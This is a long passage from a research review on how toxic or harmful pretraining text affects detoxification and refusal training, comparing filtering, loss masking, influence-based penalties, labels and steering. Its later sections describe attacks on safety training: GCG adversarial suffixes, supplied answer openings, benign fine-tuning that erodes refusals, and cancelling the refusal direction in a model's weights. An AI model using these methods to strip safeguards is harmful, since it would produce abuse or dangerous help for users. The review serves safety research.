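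All the models then went through the same two stages of fine-tuning. The first taught them to follow instructions and included examples of refusing harmful requests. The second used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems unrelated to safety. The researchers then measured the attack success rate, here the share of harmful requests that the model complied with.

| Pretraining text | Attack success after maths fine-tuning |
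|---|---|
| Raw text | 38.8% |
| Only pages rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Pages rated 0, plus rewritten versions of pages rated 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals based on pages rated 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

The model trained only on the safest pages did worst, with an attack success rate 5 points higher than the raw-text model's. Maini and colleagues explain that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. Li and colleagues make a similar argument, but the two experiments measure different things. Safety tuning brought attack success close to zero for both the standard model and the safety-pretrained one, and a large gap appeared only after the maths fine-tuning. The ablation therefore measures how long safety tuning lasts more than how easily it works.

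#### Were the runs matched?

Maini and colleagues used the same architecture and training settings throughout, but their description of the training set-up doesn't give a token count for each run. If the model given the safest text trained on fewer tokens, it might have been weaker overall. This is unlikely to be the main cause, because the model averaged 42.7% on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 42.8% for the raw-text model.

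The runs weren't matched by topic. Dropping every page rated above 0 removes whole subjects along with any harmful advice or abuse. For example, the filter would remove a page in the corpus that describes postcards of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota because of its subject, although the page doesn't encourage violence. The final safety score was the higher of two classifiers' ratings, so the filter missed fewer unsafe pages but discarded some harmless ones.

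Rewriting restores many of the missing subjects without the original wording. A language model turned the lynching page into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. The model trained on rewritten text complied with 33.6% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% for the model trained on raw text. If a model only needs knowledge of difficult subjects, developers could provide it without the original toxic text. However, rewriting also adds warnings and moral explanations, so the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the subjects themselves.

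The last two steps are weaker evidence about exposure. The refusal data consists of dialogues in which an assistant politely declines a harmful request, which is the behaviour the test measures. The moral education data turns those dialogues into articles and lessons. Much of the improvement from 33.6% to 20.0% probably comes from extra practice at refusing, which a model could get without seeing any toxic text.

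#### A partial replication

Sam and colleagues introduced the same kinds of added material at different points in pretraining and trained each model on 600 billion tokens. With ordinary sampling, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe of their four base models.

This confirms that the added material works better than filtering alone with equal training. But none of the four models trained on raw text, so the study doesn't test whether filtering alone is worse than not filtering. That claim still depends on the comparison between 43.8% and 38.8%. This 5-point gap could change with another random seed or different fine-tuning data, so basing a general rule on it would be risky.

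### Removing a subject instead of a tone

Filtering can make a model easier to control afterwards if the unwanted material is a body of knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep medical knowledge out of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects, which small models are too weak to learn well.

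They compared two main ways of filtering. Document filtering dropped every page that a classifier labelled as medical. Token removal kept the page but replaced each medical word or phrase with a placeholder, which the model never had to predict. Token removal was much more thorough. An unfiltered model needed about one seven-thousandth of the computing power to match the token-filtered model on medical text, and about one thirtieth to match the document-filtered model.

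Rathi and Radford then trained the largest models to refuse medical questions while answering other requests normally. They repeated this with three random seeds and tested the models on new questions of both kinds:

- After token removal, the model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable increase in refusals of other requests.
- After document filtering, the model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones, so it hadn't learned the distinction.

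(A variant that left medical tokens visible but didn't train the model to predict them led to slightly fewer refusals than no filtering.)

A refusal rate can't exceed 100%, so in the first result the unfiltered model refused at most about half of the medical questions, even though it had been fine-tuned to refuse them. Longer refusal training might have brought it much closer to the token-filtered model. The experiment shows that token removal makes a short course of refusal training more effective, but not whether the advantage would last through longer training.

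#### Why toxicity may be different

Rathi and Radford argue that their result doesn't contradict the studies of toxicity. To refuse medical questions, a token-filtered model only has to distinguish words it has trained on from words it hasn't, which is easy and doesn't require understanding medicine. The same method doesn't work for toxic text, which consists largely of words that also appear in harmless text, so a model trained on filtered text has seen most of the words in an insult, though not in that combination.

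They tested this by training linear probes on the models' activations. The filtered models could still separate medical from non-medical text almost as well as the unfiltered one, but they were worse at separating articles on neurology from articles on infectious disease, which requires some knowledge of both. Detecting toxicity is arguably more like the second task, because a detoxified model should still discuss immigration or religion, and has to tell contempt from criticism when both use the same vocabulary.

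The same reasoning may explain why document filtering worked so poorly. Medical words also occur in pages that aren't mainly about medicine, and those pages stayed in the corpus. So the model was trained on some medical vocabulary but not enough to understand it, which would make familiar and unfamiliar text harder to tell apart. This matters for toxicity because the filters in the C4 studies and the safety-pretraining work also drop whole documents.

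*Deep Ignorance* (2025) gives a related explanation for why filtering seems to suppress dangerous scientific knowledge better than it prevents toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. Precise facts come from few documents, so a filter can remove nearly all of them, but a model can learn contempt from many kinds of text and assemble it from ordinary words.

### Where the two designs agree and conflict

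Adding toxic text to the pretraining data makes a base model write more abuse and recognise it better, and removing toxic text does the reverse. This holds for C4 with and without its word filter, for the Pile, and for 4chan posts added to C4, so a peculiarity of 4chan is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

The two studies' results conflict for models that have been detoxified. Li and colleagues' clean model and Welbl and colleagues' unfiltered model were both trained on C4. Li and colleagues found that adding 4chan posts to C4 lowered toxicity after steering, and Welbl and colleagues found that removing C4's more toxic documents did too. If both results are right, a model trained on ordinary C4 is more toxic after detoxification than one trained on either the more toxic or the less toxic version. Toxicity after detoxification then doesn't rise or fall steadily with the share of toxic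 text in pretraining.

Such a pattern could arise if a little toxic text is enough to teach a model to write abuse but too little to give toxicity a clear direction that steering can target. A developer could then do better either by filtering more strictly or by adding much more toxic text. But nobody has trained the same model across the whole range, from strictly filtered C4 to C4 with 4chan, and steered every version in the same way. The two studies used different steering methods and model sizes, so the low points on either side of C4 may not belong to the same curve.

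The studies also conflict less than they seem to, because the large benefit from steering in the 4chan runs was on ToxiGen, which Welbl and colleagues didn't use. On RealToxicityPrompts, which both studies used, steering gave the 10% model little or no advantage at equal loss. The filtered models had a large advantage on the same prompts, but the studies calculate their scores differently, and the filtering study didn't compare models at equal loss.

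Some of the remaining disagreement may come from the tasks the researchers gave the models. Continuing a web page politely requires little knowledge of toxicity, and a model that has rarely seen abuse will seldom produce it. To refuse a harmful request, a model must first recognise it as harmful. Filtering would then help with the first task and could hurt the second, which fits the low toxicity of the filtered C4 models and the high attack success rate of the model trained only on the safest pages. A writing tool meant to avoid insults might therefore need different pretraining data from a chatbot meant to refuse dangerous requests.

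The two designs also differ in how much they raise loss. Adding 4chan posts until they made up about 10% of the corpus raised OLMo's loss by only 0.02, while the strictest filter on C4 raised loss on Wikipedia by 0.27. The mildest filter raised it by 0.06 and removed a large part of the toxic output. These losses were measured on different texts, but they suggest that very strict filtering isn't worth the increase in loss, even for a developer who cares only about toxic language.

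None of these removal studies detoxified filtered and unfiltered models with DPO, the method that gave the 10% 4chan model its clearest advantage on RealToxicityPrompts. The filtering results weaken the case that toxic pretraining text makes a model easier to steer, but they don't test the DPO result.

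## Keeping toxic text but changing what the model learns from it

In training, a model normally learns to predict each word of a toxic post, then uses that word as context for predicting the words that follow. Predicting abuse teaches the model to write it, but using abuse as context could teach the model what it means and how people respond to it. Adding 4chan posts increases both kinds of learning and filtering out toxic text reduces both, so experiments that do either can't show which kind would make a model easier to detoxify.

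Other experiments keep toxic text in the corpus but change the training signal. If a model can learn to recognise toxicity without learning to imitate it, developers may get the benefit of exposure without first making the model more toxic.

### Reading toxic text without predicting it

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, introduced a method called SLUNG, short for Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate. A classifier first finds the toxic sentences. For all other text, the loss on each token is the usual −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token. For toxic tokens, the researchers tested two replacements:

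- The masked loss is always 0, so training neither rewards nor punishes the model for predicting the token.
- The unlikelihood loss is −log(1 − p), which grows as p approaches 1, so training pushes the token's probability down.

In both versions the toxic tokens stay in the context. Suppose a thread contains an insult followed by a polite request for an apology. Masking stops the model from learning to write the insult, but the model still has to use the insult to predict the request. It therefore learns to represent the insult only in ways that help it predict harmless text.

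Wang and colleagues started from a late checkpoint of the official OLMo 1B and trained it on about 4 billion more tokens. About 5% of these (212 million) came from Reddit documents that had failed the toxicity filters for OLMo's corpus. The classifier rated 97 million of the Reddit tokens as not toxic, 81 million as possibly toxic and 34 million as definitely toxic. Every new model in the table trained on the tokens rated not toxic, but the models differed in how training handled the other two groups.

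| Model | Possibly toxic text | Definitely toxic text | Perplexity on harmless Reddit text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original OLMo 1B, no added Reddit text | left out | left out | 18.78 |
| Harmless Reddit text only | left out | left out | 17.19 |
| Ordinary training | usual loss | usual loss | 17.41 |
| Masked SLUNG | masked loss | masked loss | 17.14 |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | usual loss | unlikelihood loss | 17.91 |

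The researchers measured toxic output on 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. To measure recognition, they trained linear probes on each model's last layer to separate toxic from harmless online comments. They plotted the scores without tabulating them, but the order is clear. Ordinary training produced the most toxic model. The original OLMo was the least toxic and the worst at recognising toxicity. Both SLUNG models recognised toxicity better than the ordinarily trained model and produced much less toxic text.

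The model trained on harmless Reddit text was no better at recognising toxicity than the original. This comparison is close to the control that the 4chan study lacked, and it suggests that toxic content, rather than forum style, improves recognition. The control is imperfect because this model trained on less than half as much Reddit text as the others and the missing sentences left gaps in the threads.

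After instruction tuning on 150,000 examples from Tulu V2, recognition improved in every model, and the SLUNG models still had the best combinations of high recognition and low toxicity. But nobody has applied steering or DPO to them, so it is unknown whether they are easier to detoxify.

The comparison is also limited because the added text appeared only in roughly the last 0.13% of OLMo 1B's training, when the model could already write fluently. A model trained with masked loss from the start might understand toxic language less well, because it would never have been trained to predict it.

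A second experiment suggests that masking can make a model less accurate. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo on facts about invented authors and masked the loss on the authors' names. The model then used a name in 4.1% of its answers, compared with 34.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. But it answered 20.8% of the questions fully correctly, compared with 28.2% after ordinary fine-tuning.

### Penalising the tokens that cause toxicity

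SLUNG depends on a classifier's opinion of which sentences are toxic. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, instead estimated which training tokens cause a model to write toxic text. They used influence functions, which estimate how the probability of an output would change if a piece of training data counted slightly more. The method has four steps:

1. Take an ordinarily trained model and find the average gradient for a set of toxic continuations, meaning the change in the weights that would make them more likely. Do the same for harmless continuations and subtract the second gradient from the first. The subtraction cancels the influence of common words such as "the", which make both kinds of text more likely.
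2. Score every training token by how far learning to predict it would move the weights in the resulting direction.
3. Select tokens in the top 1% of scores, starting with the documents that contain the most and highest-scoring ones. Add one neighbouring token on each side, and stop at 2% of the corpus.
4. Train a new model with a penalty for predicting the selected tokens.

The score for a token is

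S = −(g₁ − g₂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L

where g₁ and g₂ are the average gradients for toxic and harmless continuations, ∇L is the gradient of the loss on the token, and H describes how the loss curves around the model's current weights. The new model then minimises

−Σ log p (other tokens) + λ Σ log p (selected tokens)

with λ set to 1. The second sum falls as the selected tokens become less likely, so training actively discourages them.

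When Coalson and colleagues scored whole training examples with standard influence functions, without these refinements, and removed the most influential half, toxicity fell by only 33% and perplexity rose by 21%.

#### DPO on the same models

The researchers trained four small models on a billion tokens of OpenWebText, in four passes, and then applied DPO to some of them. For comparison, they trained models on a filtered corpus, in which clean text replaced every example that scored above 0.25 on Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier. The table shows the percentage of RealToxicityPrompts prompts that drew at least one toxic continuation in 25, also according to Detoxify. A dash means the study doesn't report that combination.

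| Pretraining | Later treatment | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M | Pythia 1B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 56.0 | 57.5 | 59.1 | 59.3 |
| Ordinary | DPO | 33.0 | 40.3 | 43.3 | 47.8 |
| Filtered | none | 30.4 | 33.4 | 35.7 | 35.0 |
| Filtered | DPO | 19.4 | – | – | – |
| IF-Guide | none | 5.4 | 8.5 | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| IF-Guide | DPO | 3.5 | 7.0 | 4.8 | 9.2 |

The fourth row compares the models after DPO, a comparison missing from the other removal studies. The filtered 160M model was much less toxic than the ordinary one (19.4% against 33.0%) and had slightly lower perplexity. DPO reduced toxicity by 41% in the ordinary model, 36% in the filtered one and 35% in the IF-Guide one. Exposure to toxic text may therefore have made DPO a little more effective, but not nearly enough to offset the ordinary model's higher initial toxicity.

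In the 4chan study, the exposed model was less toxic after DPO. Both results could be right, because Coalson and colleagues used preference pairs that contrast toxic with non-toxic text rather than general ones. OpenWebText also contains far less abuse than a mixture with 10% 4chan text, so the abuse in it may have a weaker effect on DPO. Still, a developer trying to reduce toxicity would probably choose the targeted pairs, and filtering helped when those were used.

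#### The price of the penalty

IF-Guide raised perplexity by about 4% in the 160M model and 5% in the 410M model, but by 19% in Pythia 1B and 29% in Llama. DPO alone never raised it by more than 2.4%. IF-Guide's advantage is therefore convincing for the two smaller models, but some of the drop in toxicity in the larger ones may reflect a general loss of quality. Coalson and colleagues attribute the higher perplexity to the small training corpus.

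Ignoring the selected tokens raises perplexity much less than penalising them. With λ set to 0, the 410M model's perplexity didn't rise, and it produced toxic text on 26.3% of prompts, less than half the ordinary rate. The penalty lowered that figure further, to 8.5%. The paper describes the λ = 0 run both as ignoring the tokens and as filtering them out, so it isn't clear whether the model still received them as input. Either way, a large part of the toxicity came from learning to predict tokens that make up at most 2% of the corpus.

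The test favors IF-Guide somewhat, because the toxic examples that guided its search came from RealToxicityPrompts and were selected by Detoxify. On BOLD, a set of prompts about demographic groups, Pythia 1B did about equally well with DPO (5.0%) and with IF-Guide (5.4%). Results on RealToxicityPrompts were also less impressive when rated by a classifier trained to detect implicit contempt. By that measure, IF-Guide lowered Pythia 1B's toxic share from 56.3% to 23.0%, so it reduced crude language more than politely worded prejudice.

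#### Recognition and steering after IF-Guide

It is unclear whether IF-Guide models can still recognise toxicity. Coalson and colleagues asked two instruction-tuned versions of Pythia 2.8B to classify 200 sentences. The ordinary version correctly classified 87.5% of the toxic sentences but only 27.0% of the harmless ones, and the IF-Guide version 76.7% and 34.0%. Their average accuracy across the two classes was 57% and 55%, where guessing would give 50%, so neither model did the task well enough for the test to be very informative. Both models had also gone through ordinary pretraining, because the researchers applied the penalty to this model only in later fine-tuning.

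Coalson and colleagues tested steering on Pythia 1B, using the direction from the average activation for non-toxic prompts to the average for toxic ones. Moving activations further along this direction made the ordinary model's output more toxic, as expected. In the IF-Guide model, it had no effect, but moving activations the opposite way raised the toxic share to 100%. The researchers conclude that the direction suppresses toxicity in this model. Steering away from toxicity in the usual way would therefore make the model much more toxic. The test covers only the final layer, but it is a point in favour of ordinary exposure, which at least leaves a direction that standard steering methods can use.

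### Correcting the training signal early or late

The 4chan approach lets a model learn to write abuse and corrects it afterwards. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared late correction with feedback throughout pretraining in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens of the Pile. In their most successful method, conditional training, a marker before each sentence shows whether Detoxify rated it good or bad. The model learns to predict both kinds of sentence, and the developer prompts it with the "good" marker when generating text.

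The average toxicity score of unprompted text was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training. The researchers also tried switching from ordinary to conditional training 50% or 90% of the way through. Both resulting models were more toxic than the one trained conditionally from the start, and switching at 90% worked less well than switching at 50%.

An adversarial test gave a similar result. Over ten rounds, another language model wrote prompts to draw offensive replies, building on those that had worked best. Conditional training from the start always protected better than using it for only the last tenth of training, and usually better than using it for the last half. Replies to the most effective prompts had an average toxicity score of 0.96 for the ordinary model and 0.16 for the conditional one. However, the prompts were still getting more effective after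 ten rounds.

The models that started late received less feedback, so this doesn't prove that early feedback is better than the same amount of late feedback. Those models also had to learn two new markers, which made them temporarily worse for about 100 million tokens, a third of the shorter correction period.

IF-Guide worked well even when applied only after ordinary pretraining. Coalson and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models with its penalty on up to 800 million tokens, and the share of prompts with toxic output fell by a factor of 3.9 to 10.8. Perplexity rose by at most 6.5%, much less than when they penalised the larger models throughout pretraining. So a model can still be detoxified effectively after ordinary pretraining, though how well this works depends heavily on the method.

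### Labels in the 4chan study

Li and colleagues compared their approach with two older labelling methods from *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues, 2023). MEDA puts a toxicity score before a training text, and INST puts a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post" before it. The developer then adds the non-toxic label to each prompt. In the 4chan study, MEDA scored 22.02 on ToxiGen and 28.32 on RealToxicityPrompts, and INST scored 18.99 and 30.09. With weak steering, the 10% model did better than both methods on both tests and had a lower loss.

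The comparison may be unfair to MEDA. Li and colleagues describe adding the exact score from Perspective. When Prabhumoye and colleagues tried exact scores on a small model, the chance of toxic output fell by only 7%, compared with 36% with two fixed values. Li and colleagues also don't specify which corpus the two baselines used. If it was C4 alone, there was very little openly toxic text to label.

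Whether the model learns to predict the label can also matter. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) compares two 120-billion-parameter models trained on unsafe text with a special label. The models were identical except that only one learned to predict the label. They behaved equally well until the researchers fine-tuned them on risky advice, after which the model that had not learned to predict the label was markedly safer. The paper does not establish why.

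### Consequences for the 4chan result

The 4chan study doesn't test alternatives such as SLUNG or rewriting unsafe pages. So even if a model benefits from reading 4chan posts, it doesn't follow that developers should train it to predict them. A model trained with the loss masked on those posts would start out less toxic, so it might need weaker steering and lose less fluency.

This argument depends on exposure being useful because it teaches the model to recognise toxic text, which may not be the case. DPO and prompting both steer a model towards one kind of text and away from another, so they might work best on a model that has learned to write both abusive and polite text and to distinguish between them. If so, masking would remove some of the benefit along with the toxicity.

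Unwanted text can also cause harm when a model only reads it and isn't trained to predict it. Rathi and Radford point out that a model can still form representations of tokens whose loss is masked, which is a drawback if the aim is to keep knowledge out. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) uses corrupted text to separate a token's effect as context from its effect as a prediction target. One kind of corruption, replacing words predictably, did more damage as context than as a target. Masking the loss on the wrong words repaired none of the damage, while marking them as unreliable in the model's input repaired about 40%. If toxic context causes similar harm, labelling it could work better than masking, though abusive words are not the same as wrong ones.

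## Adversarial prompts and further fine-tuning

Detoxification also needs to withstand attempts to undo it. Attackers can search for prompts that defeat it. If they can also fine-tune the model, through a company's service or on a downloaded copy, they can change its behaviour directly. Customers can do damage by accident, because even fine-tuning on harmless material often weakens a model's refusals. Li and colleagues attacked their 4chan models with adversarial prompts but didn't test further fine-tuning, so the evidence on fine-tuning comes from other models.

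### Toxic language and harmful requests

Most attack tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, such as a request for help with a crime. Complying is a different failure from writing toxic text. A model can explain how to commit fraud in polite language, which Perspective would give a low toxicity score, and it can insult someone without helping anyone do harm.

It isn't obvious that training on 4chan text should help a model resist harmful requests. Posts on /pol/ contain plenty of abuse but probably few usable instructions for crimes, and the steering directions separate toxic from non-toxic statements, not dangerous from safe requests. Any benefit would have to come from something broader that toxic statements and harmful requests share, such as a general representation of unacceptable text.

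The adversarial test by Korbak and colleagues measured offensive replies, but all the attack tests below, including the one on the 4chan models, measure compliance with harmful requests.

### The attack on the 4chan models

Li and colleagues used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an automated attack that adds a string of tokens to a request and keeps adjusting the string to make the model more likely to comply. (They wrongly expand the abbreviation as "Genetic Contextual Gradient".) They used 200 prompts from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, to attack the clean model and the 10% model, each with and without strong steering. The table shows the attack success rate.

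| Model | No steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80% | 46% |
| 10% 4chan | 82% | 38.5% |

Exposure to 4chan alone gave no protection. Without steering, the 10% model complied with four more requests than the clean model, but with steering it complied with 15 fewer. Li and colleagues suggest that toxic pretraining can make a model more resistant to attacks.

The results don't show how much the adversarial strings contributed. These are base models with no refusal training, so they might have continued many of the requests without an attack. Running the same 200 requests without the strings would have shown how often this happens.

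GCG needs access to the model's weights, and anyone who has the weights can switch the steering off, which returns the 10% model to 82%. The steered results are therefore more relevant to a model that a company hosts, where an attacker could develop the strings on another model and hope that they transfer.

#### Could the difference be chance?

The attack succeeded on 92 of 200 requests for the steered clean model and on 77 for the steered 10% model. A standard test compares the difference between the two rates with its standard error:

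z = (0.46 − 0.385) / √(0.4225 × 0.5775 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 1.5

Here 0.4225 is the success rate for both models combined, and 0.5775 is the failure rate. If the two models were equally vulnerable, a gap at least this large would appear about 13% of the time (z = 1.5, p ≈ 0.13). The 95% confidence interval runs from a 2-point advantage for the clean model to a 17-point advantage for the 10% model. The researchers would have needed about 680 requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 7.5 points.

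This calculation treats the two sets of results as independent. If both models received the same requests, a paired test would be more sensitive, because it ignores requests on which the models agree. Its result depends on d, the number of requests on which the attack succeeded against exactly one of the two:

z = (92 − 77) / √d

The difference would be significant at the usual 5% level if d were 57 or less. If success on one model were unrelated to success on the other, d would be about 98. Some requests are probably harder for both models, so d is likely to be lower than that, but we can't tell whether it is as low as 57 without the outcome for each request, which Li and colleagues haven't published. Even a significant result would only show that these particular models differ, and a second pair trained with other random seeds might not.

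#### Could the difference be damage?

Strong steering damages the fluency of the 10% model (loss of 3.23) more than that of the clean model (2.88). A less coherent model may fail to give a harmful answer because it fails to give any useful answer.

How much this matters depends on what counts as a successful attack. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested GCG attacks on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. On one set of requests, the model failed to refuse 90% of the time, but a language model judge classified responses as harmful compliance only 21% of the time. They note that small models often write something irrelevant or incoherent instead of refusing or complying.

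Li and colleagues count an attack as successful when the model produces a harmful completion. Broken text therefore counts as a failed attack, so it is more likely to make the steered 10% model look better than it is, and some of the 7.5-point gap may reflect lost fluency. Broken text would have the opposite effect if any response without a refusal counted as a success.

Attacking the weakly steered models would have been a fairer test, because their losses are almost equal (2.63 and 2.65). Steering the clean model in a random direction until its loss reached 3.23 would also be a useful check. If attacks then failed about as often as they did on the 10% model, the protection would come from damage to the model rather than from a clearer representation of toxicity.

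### Filtered and unfiltered models under the same attacks

If exposure to unwanted text hardens a model, an unfiltered model should resist attacks better than a filtered one after the same post-training. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) trained a filtered and an unfiltered model at each of two sizes, 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and 3 billion parameters on 500 billion. For the filtered models, they ignored the loss on documents that the *Safety Pretraining* classifier rated 3 or higher for harm. These documents contained 5.5% of the tokens. They stayed in place in the data, so both models in each pair processed the same batches in the same order.

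At the smaller size, filtering made no clear difference. In a preliminary report with the same title, Minder, Moskvoretskii, Singhal and colleagues (2026) averaged attack success over five sets of attacks. Their best method lowered the average to 1.7%, which they describe as a 63% reduction, so the unfiltered model's average must have been about 4.6%. The filtered model's was the same or slightly higher. When a reader asked for error bars, they agreed that some of the intervals overlapped and that they couldn't call the unfiltered model safer. They also agreed that the tests were close to saturated. In one set, for example, attacks succeeded 0% of the time against the unfiltered model and about 6% against the filtered one.

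This fits the small gap that Maini and colleagues found after maths fine-tuning. In both studies the filtered model did no better than the unfiltered one, but neither gap is large enough to show that exposure to harmful text protects a model. It is also unclear whether more harmful text would help, since neither team added any to their web corpora.

#### Adding moral comments

The two teams had more success adding material to harmful text than removing that text. Minder and colleagues inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of the documents; half of the selected text was harmful and half was benign. Each comment discusses the preceding text in light of a written set of values. After the same post-training, attacks succeeded less often against models trained with any version of this method than against either the filtered or the unfiltered model.

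In one variant, the researchers kept the comments but ignored the loss on the harmful documents, so the model learned to judge harmful text without learning to write it. According to the preliminary report, this model resisted attacks better than the models trained without comments, but less well than the model that also learned to predict the harmful text.

This is the best evidence from these attack tests that learning to predict unwanted text can be useful in itself, because the comments were the same in both versions. It comes from single runs of the smaller model, on the same nearly saturated tests. If it holds, developers who mask the loss on toxic text would lose some protection. But the model that benefited had moral comments alongside the harmful text in its training data, and the 4chan posts had no such comments.

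### Harmful answers from harmless facts

A model can also learn to give harmful answers from text that contains none. Li, Tang and colleagues showed this in MedSafetyWorld, an artificial medical world with 10,000 invented drugs and 1,500 outcomes, some of them unsafe. The pretraining text contains forward statements, which go from a drug to its outcome ("drug B leads to heart failure"), and reverse statements, which go from an outcome to a drug that produces it.

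The researchers treat only reverse statements about unsafe outcomes as harmful, because these tell someone which drug to use to hurt a person. A forward statement about the same drug is an ordinary warning about side effects.

Even with the harmful statements filtered out, a model still learns from the warnings that drug B causes heart failure, and from the safe outcomes how to answer questions in the reverse direction. It can combine the two to work out that drug B is an answer when asked what causes heart failure, although no training text contains that answer.

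Li, Tang and colleagues trained models with 135 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens of this text, then fine-tuned them to refuse harmful questions. All the models refused when asked directly. The researchers then attacked the models by either supplying the opening of the answer or fine-tuning them on harmless drug questions. The table shows how often each model then gave a correct harmful answer.

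| Treatment of the pretraining text | Supplied opening | Harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful statements removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Harmful statements rewritten with warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| All statements about unsafe outcomes removed | near 0% | near 0% |
| Harmful statements removed, safety labels added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Comparing the filtered model with the unfiltered one would show whether raw exposure helped, but Li, Tang and colleagues give the unfiltered model's attack rates only in a chart. The model trained on rewritten text provides indirect evidence against exposure. It was trained on every harmful statement along with a warning, and both attacks still succeeded more often on it than on the filtered model, so the warnings didn't make up for the extra knowledge.

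Removing every mention of an unsafe outcome from the pretraining data stopped the attacks but reduced accuracy on permitted questions from 73.46% to 53.89%. Much of that loss was probably unavoidable, because some permitted questions ask about side effects and the removed text contained the answers. If those questions make up a third of the total, getting all of them wrong would lower accuracy to about 49%, even with no change on the rest.

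These results are weak evidence about toxic language. To succeed in MedSafetyWorld, a model must name the right drug, which requires it to have learned or worked out a specific fact, whereas it can produce abuse without such knowledge. The artificial text also includes passages that mention a drug and its outcome together without stating which causes which, and these may make the facts easier to reverse than in real medical writing.

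#### Labels in a larger model

The last row of the table shows the researchers' own method, which inserts the label "safe" or "unsafe" after each passage. They tested it on ordinary web text with 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, adding the labels in pretraining, fine-tuning or both. The table shows harmful compliance as rated by a language model. The requests in the 4chan test come from AdvBench, and DirectHarm4 is a similar collection.

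| Labels in pretraining | Labels in fine-tuning | GCG, AdvBench | GCG, DirectHarm4 | Supplied opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 35.7% | 21.2% | 64.2% |
| Yes | No | 60.2% | 22.4% | 65.5% |
| No | Yes | 7.4% | 4.9% | 17.7% |
| Yes | Yes | 1.6% | 2.9% | 7.5% |

All four models trained on the same web pages, so this experiment tests the effect of the labels, not of exposure to toxic text. The second row is still relevant to the 4chan study. Practice at judging text during pretraining gave no protection unless fine-tuning taught the model to use those judgments in its answers, and the model did much worse on AdvBench. Similarly, the unsteered 10% OLMo model recognised toxic statements better than the clean model but was no harder to attack.

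### Starting safety training early or late

The timing experiment by Sam and colleagues might suggest that early exposure helps. With ordinary sampling, their base models were safest when refusals, rewritten passages and tagged text first appeared 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining, and this remained true after instruction tuning. After further fine-tuning on maths problems, introducing this data at 20% gave the safest model.

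Decoding guided by the warning tags usually worked best in the models that started at the beginning of training. This method develops ten continuations in parallel and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag, so it relies on a strong association between the tag and harmful text. Against GCG attacks, however, it worked best in the models that started at 20% or 60%. With ordinary sampling, the starting point made no noticeable difference against these attacks.

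Sam and colleagues suggest that introducing safety material partway through training helps because a model may need a general grasp of language first, and that introducing it too early may teach the model only shallow cues. Early exposure to raw harmful text can't explain the benefit, because the first phase of training contained only safe text. The models that started later saw less of the harmful material than the one that started at once, and saw it later.

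The models also differed in how long they trained with safety material. Out of 600 billion tokens, the models that started at 0%, 20% and 60% trained on the mixture containing it for 600, 480 and 240 billion. The researchers acknowledge this but argue that quantity alone can't explain the results, because more safety material didn't consistently make a model safer. That argument fails if a moderate amount works best. The steered 4chan models show such a pattern, with toxicity lowest at a 10% share of 4chan data and higher on both sides. Giving every model the same amount of safety material at different times would separate the effect of timing from that of quantity.

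### What harmless fine-tuning undoes

Further training can remove far more protection than these differences in pretraining provide. Minder and colleagues fine-tuned their finished models on 60,000 examples from a chemistry education dataset. The share of direct harmful requests that succeeded rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model, and the models trained with moral comments from the start had no clear advantage. When they mixed in 3,000 safety examples from the original fine-tuning data, the rate stayed at about 2% for every model.

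An earlier version of *Beyond Safe Data* has similar results for maths problems. Li, Tang and colleagues compared their standard model, their model with safety labels, and the *Safety Pretraining* team's SafeLM, which was trained on filtered and rewritten text.

| Model | Maths problems only | Maths problems and 200 original examples | Harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.2% | 0.5% | 83.7% |
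| SafeLM | 56.0% | 8.3% | 84.9% |
| Safety labels | 41.4% | 0.0% | 80.5% |

SafeLM did much worse than the standard model here, whereas Maini and colleagues found that filtering and rewriting together made a model more robust to the same kind of fine-tuning. The results don't directly contradict each other, because SafeLM and the standard model differ in pretraining data, training length and post-training. But they show that the outcome depends strongly on post-training, and they make it risky to infer much from a gap of a few points between filtered and unfiltered models.

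The 200 extra examples were a random sample of the original fine-tuning data, not a selection of refusals, and they made up only about 3% of the new training set. A developer who controls the fine-tuning service can add such examples with little extra training, whatever the model's pretraining data. Adding them doesn't help against someone who trains on harmful examples, or who downloads the weights and leaves the extra examples out.

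### A clear direction helps the attacker too

An attacker with the weights can also remove refusals without any training, by finding the direction in the activations that corresponds to refusing and cancelling it. When Minder and colleagues did this to their models, all of them lost their resistance to harmful requests, and those trained with moral comments lost the most. The researchers suggest that a model with a sharper internal representation of harmful behaviour is easier to manipulate because the relevant direction is easier to find.

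The same risk applies to the 4chan models if exposure works as Li and colleagues propose. Reversing the steering used to detoxify a model pushes it towards toxicity. A cleaner direction would let an attacker make the 10% model more abusive with less loss of fluency, just as it lets a developer detoxify it. Even without steering, the 10% model is more toxic than the clean one.

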